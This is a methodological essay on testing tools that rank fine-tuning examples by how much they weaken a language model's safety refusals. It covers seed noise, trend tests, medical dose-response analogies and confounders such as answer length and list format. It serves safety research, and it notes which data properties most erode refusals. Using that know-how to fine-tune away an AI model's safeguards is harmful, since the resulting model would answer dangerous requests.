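Training noise can be much larger than the error from the choice of questions. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Bi-Anchor's top 100 Dolly examples with five seeds, the standard deviation of the ASR was 17.4 points, or 21.4 points when measured by keyword match. All five models answered the same 520 requests and always chose the most probable next token, so the variation can't have come from the questions or from random sampling of answers. The standard error from the choice of questions at that ASR is about 2.2 points.

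Results seem to vary less between seeds when the training set is larger, but they still vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, again with five seeds. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. Random sampling of the answers caused part of this variation.

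Wang and colleagues report only one run per bin, so the reversal on Llama 3.1 remains unexplained. If the standard deviation between seeds is above 5.4 points, a gap of 14.9 points between two single runs is within the 95% range expected by chance. In He and colleagues' tests on Dolly, the standard deviation ranged from 1.2 to 17.4 points, but those tests used training sets a tenth of the size of Wang and colleagues' bins, so the figures may not apply here. Rerunning S2 and S3 a few times would show whether the reversal is more than noise.

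Repeated runs on one list of questions don't reveal the noise from the questions, as Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out. The two have to be added. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $r$ is the number of runs per bin, then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{r}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With an ASR of 30%, 550 questions, three runs and a standard deviation of 7 points across runs, the total standard error is 4.5 points. Using 5,000 questions lowers it only to 4.1, while using nine runs lowers it to 3.0. Most graded tests would probably gain more from extra runs than from extra questions.

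The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap the tester wants to detect. If the standard deviation is again 7 points and we ignore question noise, a tester needs about 4 runs per bin for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap between two bins, 8 for a 10-point gap and 31 for a 5-point gap. Few testers will do 31 runs per bin, so they usually won't be able to tell whether a small gap between neighbouring bins is real.

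Extra runs also don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. So a bin full of one-word answers could look dangerous with every seed.

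### How often chance makes or breaks a monotone curve

If a score is useless and all the bins are equally harmful, noise decides their order. Every order is then equally likely, so $m$ bins come out in the right order with probability $1/m!$. Requiring the right order is therefore a strict test with five bins (1 in 120) but a very weak one with two (1 in 2).

A good ranker can also fail a test that requires every bin to be in the right order. Suppose each bin is truly more harmful than the next by the same amount, and the noise in each bin's measured ASR is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to that amount. Any two neighbouring bins then come out in the right order 76% of the time, and the chance that all the bins do is lower.

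| Bins | Useless ranker looks monotone | Good ranker looks monotone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 17% | 54% |
| 4 | 4% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 25% |

With five bins and one run per bin, the good ranker passes 25% of the time. Averaging four runs per bin halves the noise and raises the pass rate to 70%.

A monotone curve across five bins is therefore fairly strong evidence that a ranker isn't useless, but a non-monotone curve is weak evidence that it's bad. Luck can't explain SQSD's 10 monotone curves out of 12. It might explain one or both of the monotone curves that the rival methods produced in 30 attempts, since 30 useless rankings would have a 22% chance of producing at least one.

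### Tests for a trend

A trend test uses more of the data than a yes-or-no verdict. With one run per bin, the tester can count how many of the 120 possible orders are at least as good as the observed one. Dividing that count by 120 gives the p-value, which is the probability that a useless score would do at least this well. One order is perfect and four others have a single swap between neighbours, so a ranking with one such swap, like LARF's on Qwen3-8B and Dolly, has a p-value of 5/120, or 4.2%.

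With several runs per bin, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test extends the same idea. Here are invented ASRs (%) for five bins and three seeds.

| Bin | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 52 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| S2 | 30 | 41 | 25 | 32 |
| S3 | 35 | 22 | 27 | 28 |
| S4 | 24 | 37 | 29 | 30 |
| S5 | 12 | 20 | 10 | 14 |

The ranker would fail a pass/fail test for monotonicity on each of the three seeds. It would also fail on the means, because S4 is two points above S3.

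The test compares each run in the riskier of two bins with each run in the safer one, which gives nine comparisons per pair of bins. The test statistic is the number of comparisons in which the run from the riskier bin has the higher ASR.

| | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| S2 | | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| S3 | | | 3 | 9 |
| S4 | | | | 9 |

The total, $J$, is 77 out of 90. A useless score would average 45. With $N=15$ runs in $m=5$ bins of $r=3$, the variance of $J$ under a useless score is

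$$\mathrm{Var}(J)=\frac{N^2(2N+3)-m\,r^2(2r+3)}{72}=97.5,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 9.9. The observed total is 3.2 standard deviations above 45, and a useless score would get this far less than one time in a thousand. With so few runs, a computer can also shuffle the 15 results among the bins many times and count how often $J$ reaches 77, which avoids relying on the normal approximation.

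The Cochran–Armitage test is a trend test for proportions, so it looks like the natural choice for ASRs. It gives the bins evenly spaced weights $w_i$, here 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If $x_i$ is the number of harmful answers out of $n$ in bin $i$, and $\bar p$ is the overall share of harmful answers,

$$z=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\,n\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

For the Llama-2 curve that got a cross because of four answers, $z$ is 18, and anything above about 2 counts as a significant trend. But the test assumes that all 2,750 answers are independent, as if each came from a separately trained model. They came from five training runs. If one run goes badly, hundreds of answers change together, and the formula overstates the strength of the evidence.

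This error can make an erratic pattern look like a clear trend. On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the ASRs for Self-Inf-N go from 48% to 35%, 7%, 36% and 21% across the five bins, yet the Cochran–Armitage test gives a $z$ of 8.7. A test of the bins' order gives a p-value of 24%, because three pairs are out of order and 29 of the 120 possible orders have three or fewer such pairs. Testers should therefore treat the training run, rather than the answer, as the unit of analysis, and use the Cochran–Armitage test only to rule out noise from the questions.

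Neither test can establish that a ranking is monotone. Suppose the true ASRs of S1 to S5 are 50, 20, 40, 30 and 10%. The downward trend would be highly significant with enough runs, but S2 is still much safer than S3.

### Testing the order itself

To test for misplaced bins, a tester needs to measure how far the results are from the nearest monotone curve. Isotonic regression finds that curve, which has the smallest sum of squared distances from the measured means. The usual method works down the list from S1. If a mean is higher than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. If that average is higher than the mean before it, the method averages all three, and so on. In the invented data, only S3 and S4 are out of order, so the means of 45, 32, 28, 30 and 14 become 45, 32, 29, 29 and 14.

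Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, build a test on this distance. They consider a randomised experiment in which an algorithm predicts how much each person will benefit from a treatment. They group people by predicted benefit, estimate the average benefit in each group, and test whether these averages follow the predicted order. They assume that the order is right (the null hypothesis) and reject this only if the estimates are too far from every curve with that order.

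For a graded test with independent runs, let $\bar h_i$ be the mean ASR in bin $i$, $\hat h_i$ the isotonic value and $v$ the variance of a bin mean due to training. The distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{v}\sum_i(\bar h_i-\hat h_i)^2.$$

In the invented data, the standard deviation between runs within a bin is 6.8 points, so $v$ is 46/3, or 15.3, and $D$ is 2/15.3, or 0.13. The benchmark for $D$ is the worst case that the null hypothesis allows, in which all the bins are equally harmful and only noise orders them. Simulating that case many times gives the distribution of $D$, known as chi-bar-squared. For five bins, $D$ exceeds 7.7 in 5% of simulations and 0.13 in about 94%, so the data give no reason to doubt the order.

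But the test's failure to reject the order is only weak evidence for it. With three runs per bin, the test would have rejected the order only if S4's mean had reached about 43%, 15 points above S3's. Imai and Li say their test is likely to be conservative because it has to allow for the worst case. It also relies on large samples, so the cut-off of 7.7 is only a rough guide with three runs per bin.

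A useless score will usually pass too, since equally harmful bins satisfy the null hypothesis. Imai and Li therefore also test whether all the groups have the same average effect. A tester can do much the same with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. The invented ranker does well on both tests, because its trend is very unlikely to be chance and its one reversal is well within the noise. A ranker that shows no trend and no significant reversal has probably been tested with too few runs.

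### The case against bins

Medical researchers have argued for decades about dividing continuous variables into bins. *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies* found that 61% of the articles it examined from five medical journals split a continuous risk factor into groups, most often four or five. In *Against quantiles* (2012), Bennette and Vickers argue that researchers should stop using equal-sized groups, such as fifths, as their main analysis.

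They object first to the number of comparisons. Five bins form ten pairs, so a researcher who tests every pair and reports the significant ones will often report differences that arose by chance. They also object that each study's groups depend on its own data, so the lowest quarter in one study may cover quite a different range from the lowest quarter in another. Likewise, S1 in Dolly may cover quite a different range from S1 in Alpaca.

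Their most important objection is that an average hides differences within a group. In their example, men in the top quarter for a prostate cancer blood marker had an average risk of 30%, but the risk was 22% for those between the 75th and 85th percentiles and 54% for the top 5%. Similarly, if a ranker's S1 has an ASR of 60%, a few hundred very damaging examples may be responsible, and a team that deletes the whole bin may throw away a lot of harmless data.

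Bins can also create patterns. In a study of the hormone estradiol and prostate cancer, the odds of cancer in the second, third and fourth quarters of estradiol level were 0.53, 0.40 and 0.56 times those in the lowest quarter. The researchers concluded that the relationship wasn't linear, but Bennette and Vickers reply that this is hard to tell because the confidence intervals are so wide (0.32 to 0.98 for the last quarter). Reading a small rise between S3 and S4 as a flaw in the ranker would be the same mistake.

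Bennette and Vickers would keep the score continuous and fit a smooth curve to it. The curve could be a spline, which joins several short curves smoothly; a fractional polynomial, which combines powers of the score; or lowess, which fits a small regression around each point. In the prostate example, estimates based on quarters were wrong by more than five percentage points for nearly a third of men, compared with about one in 15 for a spline.

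Testers of data rankers can't copy this directly. Each patient either gets cancer or doesn't, but ASR can only be measured on a model, and training a model takes many examples, so some grouping is unavoidable. The groups can be much narrower than fifths, though. With a dataset the size of Alpaca, a tester could choose 15 points along the ranking, train one model on the 1,000 examples nearest each point, and fit a smooth curve of ASR against score. This takes the same 15 runs as five bins with three seeds, but a sharp rise near the top would show up instead of being averaged out. The scatter around the curve gives an estimate of the noise. That estimate depends on the curve having roughly the right shape, but repeating one or two of the points with new seeds would provide a check.

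*Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* argues that grouping has an important role and will probably keep it. Bennette and Vickers themselves use equal groups for a first look at the data. Grouping is more useful when a team will act on the boundaries. For example, a team that plans to sort its data into accept, review and reject needs to know the average ASR in each group.

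### Choosing a ranker on the test that judges it

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the score before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues sometimes broke this assumption with SQSD by rejecting their first choice, the most sensitive starting checkpoint, when its scores predicted the damage poorly.

Reporting only the best of several versions can greatly raise the pass rate. The good but noisy ranker from earlier looks monotone in 25% of tests with five bins. If a developer tests five equally good versions and reports the best, the chance that at least one looks monotone is 77%. The developer may believe that the reported version is better when it only had the luckiest runs. With five versions of a useless score, the chance rises only to 4%. This selection is therefore more likely to make a noisy ranker look reliable than to make a useless one look good.

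The damage seems limited for SQSD, because all four Qwen3-8B settings used the first-choice checkpoint and all four curves were monotone. For Alpaca, that checkpoint even came from a trial run on Dolly. But there was a second overlap, because Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity by the safety of a model's answers, by default to the same 550 questions they used for the main results. So even a first-choice checkpoint may suit those questions better than it suits other questions.

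A held-out dataset would solve this problem. Wang and colleagues ranked 5,000 Alpaca examples but used 50,000 in another experiment, so they had enough data for one. They could have chosen the checkpoint on one set of 5,000, with as many attempts as they liked, before fixing the formula and every setting. They could then have scored 5,000 examples not used in the trial runs, split them into bins, trained on each bin, and reported the curve whatever it looked like. Ideally, the final test would also use a new list of harmful requests.

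Economists take the same precaution. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) forms its groups with a score built on separate data. When data is scarce, Imai and Li use cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts, tests each part with a score built on the others, and averages the results. A tester could split a dataset in half, tune on each half and test on the other. The two halves might lead to different checkpoints, so the average would describe the tuning procedure rather than one fixed score. That is more useful to someone planning to use SQSD on a new model, because they will have to choose a checkpoint themselves.

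Tuning on Dolly and testing on Alpaca is a harder test, but a failure could mean either that the original success was luck or that the checkpoint suits only Dolly. Splitting each dataset as well would help to separate these explanations. Whichever test they use, developers who see a poor curve, change the checkpoint and test again on the same examples have turned those examples into tuning data, and need a new set for the final test.

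## Check the pattern against medicine's standards for dose-response evidence

A trend test can show that harm really falls from S1 to S5, but not why. Medical researchers have faced the same problem since the 1950s. People who are more exposed to a suspected cause often have more disease, a pattern called a dose-response gradient, but sometimes the disease turns out to have a different cause.

### Smoking and the biological gradient

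The best-known gradient comes from a study of 40,701 British doctors by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who recorded how much the doctors smoked and then tracked their deaths. In the first four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 or over died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The age-adjusted lung cancer death rate per 100,000 was 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for men who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

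Hill returned to lung cancer in a 1965 lecture on how to judge whether an association is causal. He listed nine things to consider, including what he called the biological gradient. He thought the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked added a great deal to the fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. Smokers might differ from non-smokers in many ways, such as where they live or what they drink, but far fewer of those differences would also increase step by step with the number of cigarettes. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill's argument that a rival cause would have to be "so intimately linked with cigarette smoking and with the amount of smoking" that researchers should easily detect it.

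Hill thought that if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case for causation would have been weaker but not refuted, because a causal link can have a complicated shape. He also warned that exposure is often hard to measure, and he didn't want his nine points treated as "hard and fast rules". *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that the lecture became famous as a checklist anyway.

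The number of cigarettes smoked a day is only part of the dose. Peto writes in *Influence of dose and duration of smoking on lung cancer rates* that smoking three times as many cigarettes a day may only triple the effect, while smoking for three times as long might multiply it by about 100. Similarly, the harm from a bin of training data depends on the learning rate and the number of passes as well as on the examples.

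### How much weight GRADE gives a gradient

Many medical guideline writers decide how far to trust a dose-response gradient using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do, start at low because exposed and unexposed people may differ in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

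A gradient can raise that rating. For example, each extra gray (a unit of radiation dose) of radiotherapy after prostate surgery is associated with a 2% increase in relapse-free survival, which makes it more likely that the radiotherapy is the cause. But reviewers should not raise the rating if they suspect that a confounder produced the gradient.

*GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023) limits the increase for a dose-response gradient to one level, even if nobody can name a plausible confounder, whereas a very large effect can raise the rating by two. Before raising the rating for a gradient, reviewers should ask whether the analysis was sound and whether confounding could explain the gradient. They should also check that the gradient appears within studies as well as between them, that different studies agree, and that other evidence supports it, such as a known biological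 mechanism.

A sound analysis needs enough doses. One review of the painkiller rofecoxib found that the relative risk of heart and circulation problems (the risk for people taking the drug divided by the risk for those not taking it) was 1.33 at up to 25 mg a day and 2.19 at higher doses. The difference was statistically significant, but two points can't show the shape of a curve. A test of only the top and bottom of a ranking has the same weakness. Murad and colleagues add that comparing only the extreme groups can give a larger effect than analyzing all the doses, a good reason not to judge a ranker by its spread alone.

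Medicine's practice of checking for a gradient within each study also applies to ranking tools. A review of eggs and heart failure found a gradient across studies, although several of the individual studies had none. Differences between the populations could have produced the overall gradient. If Alpaca weakens refusals more than GSM8K does, a score that only puts Alpaca examples above GSM8K examples will give a falling curve on the pooled data without ordering either dataset correctly. Testers can avoid this by ranking each dataset separately, as Wang and colleagues did with Dolly and Alpaca.

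Even a credible gradient doesn't mean the effect is large. Murad and colleagues give the example of air pollution, which may have a relative risk of only 1.01 for heart attacks.

### Trials that assign the dose

Unlike Doll and Hill, who couldn't set how much doctors smoked, drug developers can choose each patient's dose. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) is the American edition of the international guideline ICH E4, which EMA's *ICH E4 Dose response information to support drug registration* still lists as current in Europe. One design it describes is the parallel dose-response trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to several fixed doses. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, smoking and every other trait, measured or not, so a gradient across the groups must come from the dose or from chance.

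Drug companies have often brought drugs to market at higher doses than patients needed, so regulators care about how doses are chosen. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Starts With US FDA Meetings Early In Development* reports that the FDA, in its final guidance on cancer drugs, still recommends comparing doses in a randomised parallel trial.

Many of these trials include a placebo group. If every dose is above the level needed for the drug's full effect, the curve will be flat, and only a comparison with the placebo group will show that the drug works. The model's ASR before fine-tuning has the same role in a graded test.

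The guideline also covers problems with titration, where a doctor raises each patient's dose until the drug works. The patients who respond worst end up on the highest doses, so the drug can appear to work less well at high doses even if a higher dose would help everyone.

### Curves that flatten or bend

The effect of a real cause doesn't always increase steadily with the dose. In a review of exercise and severe COVID-19, the benefit levelled off at roughly 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week. Other exposures have no effect until they pass a threshold.

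Language models may have thresholds too. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, its parameters at first moved quickly along the danger directions, but its Safety Score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score fell below 1. If a model can drift somewhat without becoming much less safe, the safer end of a graded curve might be flat because the examples in those bins are equally mild, or because the training was too short to push the model past its threshold. Training for longer on the same bins would help to distinguish these explanations.

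Flat stretches still count as monotone, but some medical curves change direction. The best-documented example is probably the relationship between body mass index (weight relative to height) and death rates. A meta-analysis of 230 studies, with 30.3 million participants and 3.74 million deaths, found a J-shaped curve, with higher death rates among both very thin and very heavy people. Illnesses that cause weight loss probably explain some of the deaths among thin people. Smoking can't fully explain the shape, because it also appears among non-smokers.

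The J-shaped curve doesn't mean that weight is irrelevant to health. Murad and colleagues allow such a curve to raise certainty if many studies repeat it, because researchers can use it to predict the outcome from the exposure. That defence doesn't work for a data risk ranker, because the whole purpose of its score is to order examples by risk, and body mass index was never meant to order people that way.

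A U-shaped score could be useful if its shape were stable, because someone could re-rank the examples by their distance from the middle. Self-Inf-N's ranking of Alpaca gave such a curve for Llama 3.1 on AdvBench, with an ASR above 80% at both ends. For Qwen3-8B, on the same dataset and test questions, the ASR rose from 2.7% in S1 to 43.3% in S5. Re-ranking by distance from the middle would have made Qwen3-8B's safest and riskiest bins look equally dangerous.

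### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

In the 1980s, several studies compared the coffee habits of people with and without pancreatic cancer. In one, the relative risk was 2.1 for people who drank one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four cups and 3.2 for five or more, compared with people who drank none. The risk rose with each increase in consumption, but later studies that followed healthy people over time found that coffee doesn't cause the disease.

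Murad and colleagues attribute the association between coffee and pancreatic cancer to smoking. A meta-analysis of 42 studies put the relative risk of pancreatic cancer at 1.5 for 10 cigarettes a day, rising to 2.1 for 40. Smokers also drink more coffee, about a tenth of a cup more for each daily cigarette, so a person who smokes 40 a day would drink about four extra cups. Because people who drink more coffee tend to smoke more, their cancer risk would be higher even if coffee were harmless.

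This shows how a confounder can produce a gradient, but smoking probably wasn't the only cause of this one. Suppose coffee has no effect, everyone who drinks five cups a day also smokes 40 cigarettes, and nobody who avoids coffee smokes. The relative risk for heavy coffee drinkers would then be 2.1, well short of 3.2. The rest must be due to chance or another flaw. Critics of the best-known coffee study pointed to its comparison group, which included many patients with digestive disorders who may have cut down on coffee.

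The same arithmetic is useful for testing rankers. A confounder can't explain a difference larger than its own effect, so a tester who suspects one should measure that effect directly.

Hill expected that if another cause varied with the amount people smoked, it would be easy to find. Murad and colleagues are less optimistic, and I think they have the better argument, because a confounder is by definition linked to the exposure and, as a cause of the disease, will usually have its own dose-response gradient.

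### A score is not a dose

A graded test is stronger than Doll and Hill's studies in one respect, because the tester decides which model trains on which bin. The models start as identical copies, so differences between them before training can't explain a difference in ASR. If models trained on S1 have a higher ASR than models trained on S5 across repeated runs, the choice of bin caused the difference.

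It's harder to show that the harm comes from the property the score is meant to measure. In a dose-ranging trial, the 10 mg and 50 mg groups take different amounts of the same drug, but S1 and S5 contain different examples, which may differ in length, format and topic as well as in risk. The tester assigns bins to models but can't assign scores to examples, because an example's score depends on its text, much as a patient's dose in a titration trial depends on how well the patient responds.

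The amount of training data is closer to a dose. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, Qwen3-8B's Safety Score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. A tester can also vary the share of risky examples in a fixed amount of data.

Confounding doesn't matter for every use of a score. A team that wants to delete the riskiest fifth of the dataset it tested doesn't need to know why that fifth is harmful. Similarly, a medical risk score can use age to predict heart attacks even if no one has established how age causes them. Doctors judge such scores partly by their calibration.

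The cause matters more when a team uses the score on new data. If a ranker works on Dolly only because Dolly's short answers happen to be harmful, it will fail on a dataset whose short answers are harmless. The team might also be computing gradients when it could rank the examples by word count instead.

### Answer length as a confounder

Answer length is the best-studied confounder in this field. When Guan and colleagues picked the 100 Dolly and Alpaca examples with the highest plain self-influence, over 90% had very short answers. In one example, the question was whether Tokyo, Riyadh and three other places were cities or countries, and the answer was "cities".

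Short answers get large gradients because the first token and the end marker dominate their average loss. If the first token has a loss of 4, an early end marker has a loss of 7 and every other token has a loss of 1, then a three-token answer, including the marker, has an average loss of (4 + 1 + 7)/3 = 4. A 60-token answer that ends where the model predicts, so that its end marker also has a loss of 1, has an average of (4 + 59)/60 = 1.05. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dolly, with losses from 2 to 12 for the 1,000 shortest answers but mostly between 1 and 4 for medium and long ones.

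This is why SQSD ranked the shortest answers first, and lost its monotone curve, when it left out the scaling of updates. When SQSD trained Qwen3-8B on fifths of Dolly ranked by answer length alone, ASR had no consistent relationship with length, and the shortest answers did the least harm.

Guan and colleagues found the opposite with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They drew 100 random examples from each of several length groups, trained on each set, and tested the models on requests about illegal activity. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens did the most harm. The researchers suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which short examples retrain. But the resulting models were poor assistants. After training on the examples with the highest plain self-influence, Llama-2's score on a general usefulness test fell from 5.4 to about 1.6.

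The two experiments differ in the model, the number of examples, the test questions, the judge and the method of fine-tuning, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Because of the reversal, a score that only favours short answers could look excellent in a test on Llama-2 and fail on Qwen3-8B. A tester who used only Llama-2 might wrongly conclude that the score detects dangerous examples.

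Self-Inf-N scores still depend on answer length because the formula rewards long answers. Raising the length from 9 tokens to 99 adds as much to the score as a tenfold rise in self-influence (ignoring the small constant in the formula), and when two examples have equal self-influence, the one with the longer answer ranks higher. Whether this reward offsets the preference for short answers depends on the dataset.

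Scaling is a better remedy because it removes the size of the update from the score. But the direction of the update could still vary with answer length, since the first token and the end marker make up a large share of a short answer. Wang and colleagues chart the average answer length in each bin for the unscaled version of SQSD but not for the scaled one, so length may still explain part of the scaled version's curve.

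### Format, topic and similarity

Format can also have a large effect. He and colleagues observed that the 100 Alpaca examples they ranked most harmful by hidden states were mainly lists. Hsiung and colleagues then sorted Alpaca by hidden state into 20 clusters, each with its own question format, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a list cluster. These examples did 15.7% more damage than the ranker's top 100. On Dolly, a cluster of similar examples did 16.3% more damage than the top 100.

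The ranker seems to have found more than just lists. When He et al. trained the same model on 100 random Alpaca lists, the ASR was 39.4%, well below the 71.0% for the top 100 by hidden states. The list cluster may have done more harm because its examples were unusually alike. Hsiung and colleagues favour this explanation and argue that a model overfits to a uniform training set and so loses its safeguards.

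If they are right, similarity within a bin is another confounder, which nobody could spot by looking at single examples. A score that groups similar examples in S1 would produce a high ASR there even if each example were fairly harmless in ordinary, mixed data. Testers can check for this by measuring the average similarity between examples in each bin.

Topic and task are hard to separate from length. Dolly labels its examples by task, and the short answers that plain self-influence picked include trivia, classification and information extraction. A tester who adjusts only for length may still be comparing trivia questions with classification tasks.

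These surface properties can also have much larger effects than medical researchers expect from confounders. GRADE lets reviewers raise their rating of the evidence when the relative risk is above 2, because few confounders are strong enough to produce a risk that large. In He and colleagues' experiments, maths questions chosen by keyword led to 4.3 times the ASR of random examples. A large spread is therefore weaker evidence against confounding than a large relative risk is in medicine.

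### Rank within groups of similar examples

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means dividing the data into groups that have similar values of the suspected confounder and comparing within each group. To stratify by length, the tester splits the dataset into short, medium and long answers and ranks each group separately. S1 then consists of the riskiest fifth of each group. The tester fills the other bins the same way, so all five have nearly the same mix of lengths.

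A hypothetical ranker scores examples only by answer length. Half the examples in the dataset have short answers, and the ASR depends only on the share of short answers in a bin, rising from 10% when none are short to 50% when all are.

| Bin | Short answers, ordinary bins | ASR | Short answers, stratified bins | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90% | 46% | 50% | 30% |
| S2 | 70% | 38% | 50% | 30% |
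| S3 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| S4 | 30% | 22% | 50% | 30% |
| S5 | 10% | 14% | 50% | 30% |

The ordinary test gives a monotone curve with a spread of 32 points. Stratifying by length makes the curve flat, because the score contains no information about risk beyond length.

A stratified test needs no more training runs than an ordinary one, and it can cover several properties at once. For example, three length groups, two formats (lists and prose) and three kinds of task make 18 groups. With 5,000 examples, each group would average 278, or about 56 per bin. Some groups will be much smaller, and the tester may have to merge them.

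Matching is an alternative when the groups get too small. For each example in S1, the tester looks for one in S5 with the same format and task and a similar length, then trains one model on the matched S1 examples and another on the matched S5 examples. This drops examples without a match, which may be the most unusual and most damaging ones.

The tester should also report the ordinary curve, because length may be one of the ways an example does harm. If short answers weaken refusals by retraining the first few tokens, a ranker is correct to put them near the top, and stratifying by length would hide this. The ordinary curve shows how well the score sorts this dataset. The tester needs the stratified curve to see whether the score adds any information beyond word count.

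A good control is to sort the data by answer length alone, train on each fifth and compare the curve with the one from the real score. But a control curve that isn't monotone, like the one for Qwen3-8B, doesn't fully rule out length as the explanation. If answers of medium length did the most harm, a score that favoured medium lengths could produce a falling curve even though sorting from short to long didn't. The tester should therefore also calculate the spread in measured ASR between the most and least harmful length bins. If that spread is 20 points and the real score's is 69, length alone probably can't explain the score's result. The same control works for format and task.

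Testers can also change the suspected confounder directly, which epidemiologists can't. They could take 1,000 examples written as lists, randomly choose half, rewrite those as prose with the same content, and train one model on each half. Because the split is random, a difference in ASR beyond the noise between runs would come from the rewriting. Testers could also check the ranker by scoring the rewritten examples again. If the rewriting lowers the ASR but hardly changes the scores, the scores don't reflect something that made the original examples harmful.

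## Test by mixing and removal as well as in isolation

The graded tests described so far are isolation tests, which train each model on one bin to measure the harm that bin can do by itself. A team that deletes S1 will train on the other four bins together, and a company that buys new examples will add them to the data it already has. A bin's harm can be very different when it is mixed with other data. For example, when He and colleagues trained on only the 100 Alpaca examples that Bi-Anchor ranked riskiest, the ASR was about twice as high as when they trained on all of Alpaca, including those 100.

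Mixing tests add the ranked examples to other data, and removal tests delete them from the full dataset.

### Why individual effects don't add up

Training examples can duplicate, reinforce or offset one another. The table gives invented ASRs for three pairs of example groups. The model's ASR before fine-tuning is 0%.

| Pair | First group alone | Second group alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
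| A and B, near-copies of each other | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| C and D, which reinforce each other | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| E and F, where F consists of refusals | 30% | 0% | 8% |

In isolation, A looks six times as harmful as C, but a removal test reverses their order. Deleting A from the first pair lowers the ASR by only 2 points, because the model learns nearly the same thing from B, while deleting C from the second pair lowers it by 25 points. F looks irrelevant in isolation, yet deleting it raises the ASR from 8% to 30%.

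Copies cause the same problem in very simple statistics. The average of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0 is 4. Deleting one of the tens lowers the average by 1.5, but deleting both lowers it by 4, which is more than twice as much. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version of this for linear regression. Suppose a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example, each with leverage $h$ (a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards itself). Then

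$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}.$$

For the two tens, $h$ is 1/5, so the ratio is 1.6/0.6, or 2.67, which matches 4/1.5. With four copies and the same leverage, the ratio is 16.

Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where two deletions each push a prediction the same way but together push it less than one of them does alone. Either can make the top $k$ examples the wrong ones to delete, even if each example's individual effect is estimated exactly. As a partial remedy, they delete the most influential example, retrain, rescore the remaining examples and repeat. For every $k$ they tried, this worked better than scoring all the examples only once, on two small tabular datasets and on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

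The repeated method still fails if the most influential single example doesn't belong to the most influential set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point example in which the best three points to delete don't include the best single one. Checking every possible set quickly becomes impractical, since even at a microsecond per set, checking all the sets of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days. For some linear models, Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact shortcut that takes the top $k$ scores, adjusts every score for how far that set moves the result, and repeats until the set stops changing. The adjusted scores depend on $k$, so the best order for deleting 10 examples can differ from the best order for deleting 100.

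The shortcut relies on the algebra of a single regression coefficient and doesn't apply to a language model's ASR. But a team could imitate the repeated method in large steps. It would delete the riskiest 5% of its data, retrain, score the remaining data with the new model and delete the next 5%.

Adding up individual effects may work better than these examples suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used influence functions, which use an example's gradient and the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of deleting that example. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They built most of the groups from similar examples to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. They added up the estimates in each group, then retrained without the group to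 measure the actual effect. The Spearman correlation between the summed estimates and the actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

The sums usually put the groups in nearly the right order but underestimated the size of the effect, as expected from amplification. Koh and colleagues expect the sum to overestimate the effect when examples are added instead of deleted. The near-copies A and B show both errors. The effects of adding each one alone sum to 60 points, but adding both together adds only 32. The effects of deleting each one alone sum to 4 points, but deleting both removes 32.

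This is encouraging, but it may not apply to rankers. Koh and colleagues used only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and they list neural networks as an open question. They also built artificial datasets in which the estimated and actual effects had opposite signs, so high correlations are not guaranteed.

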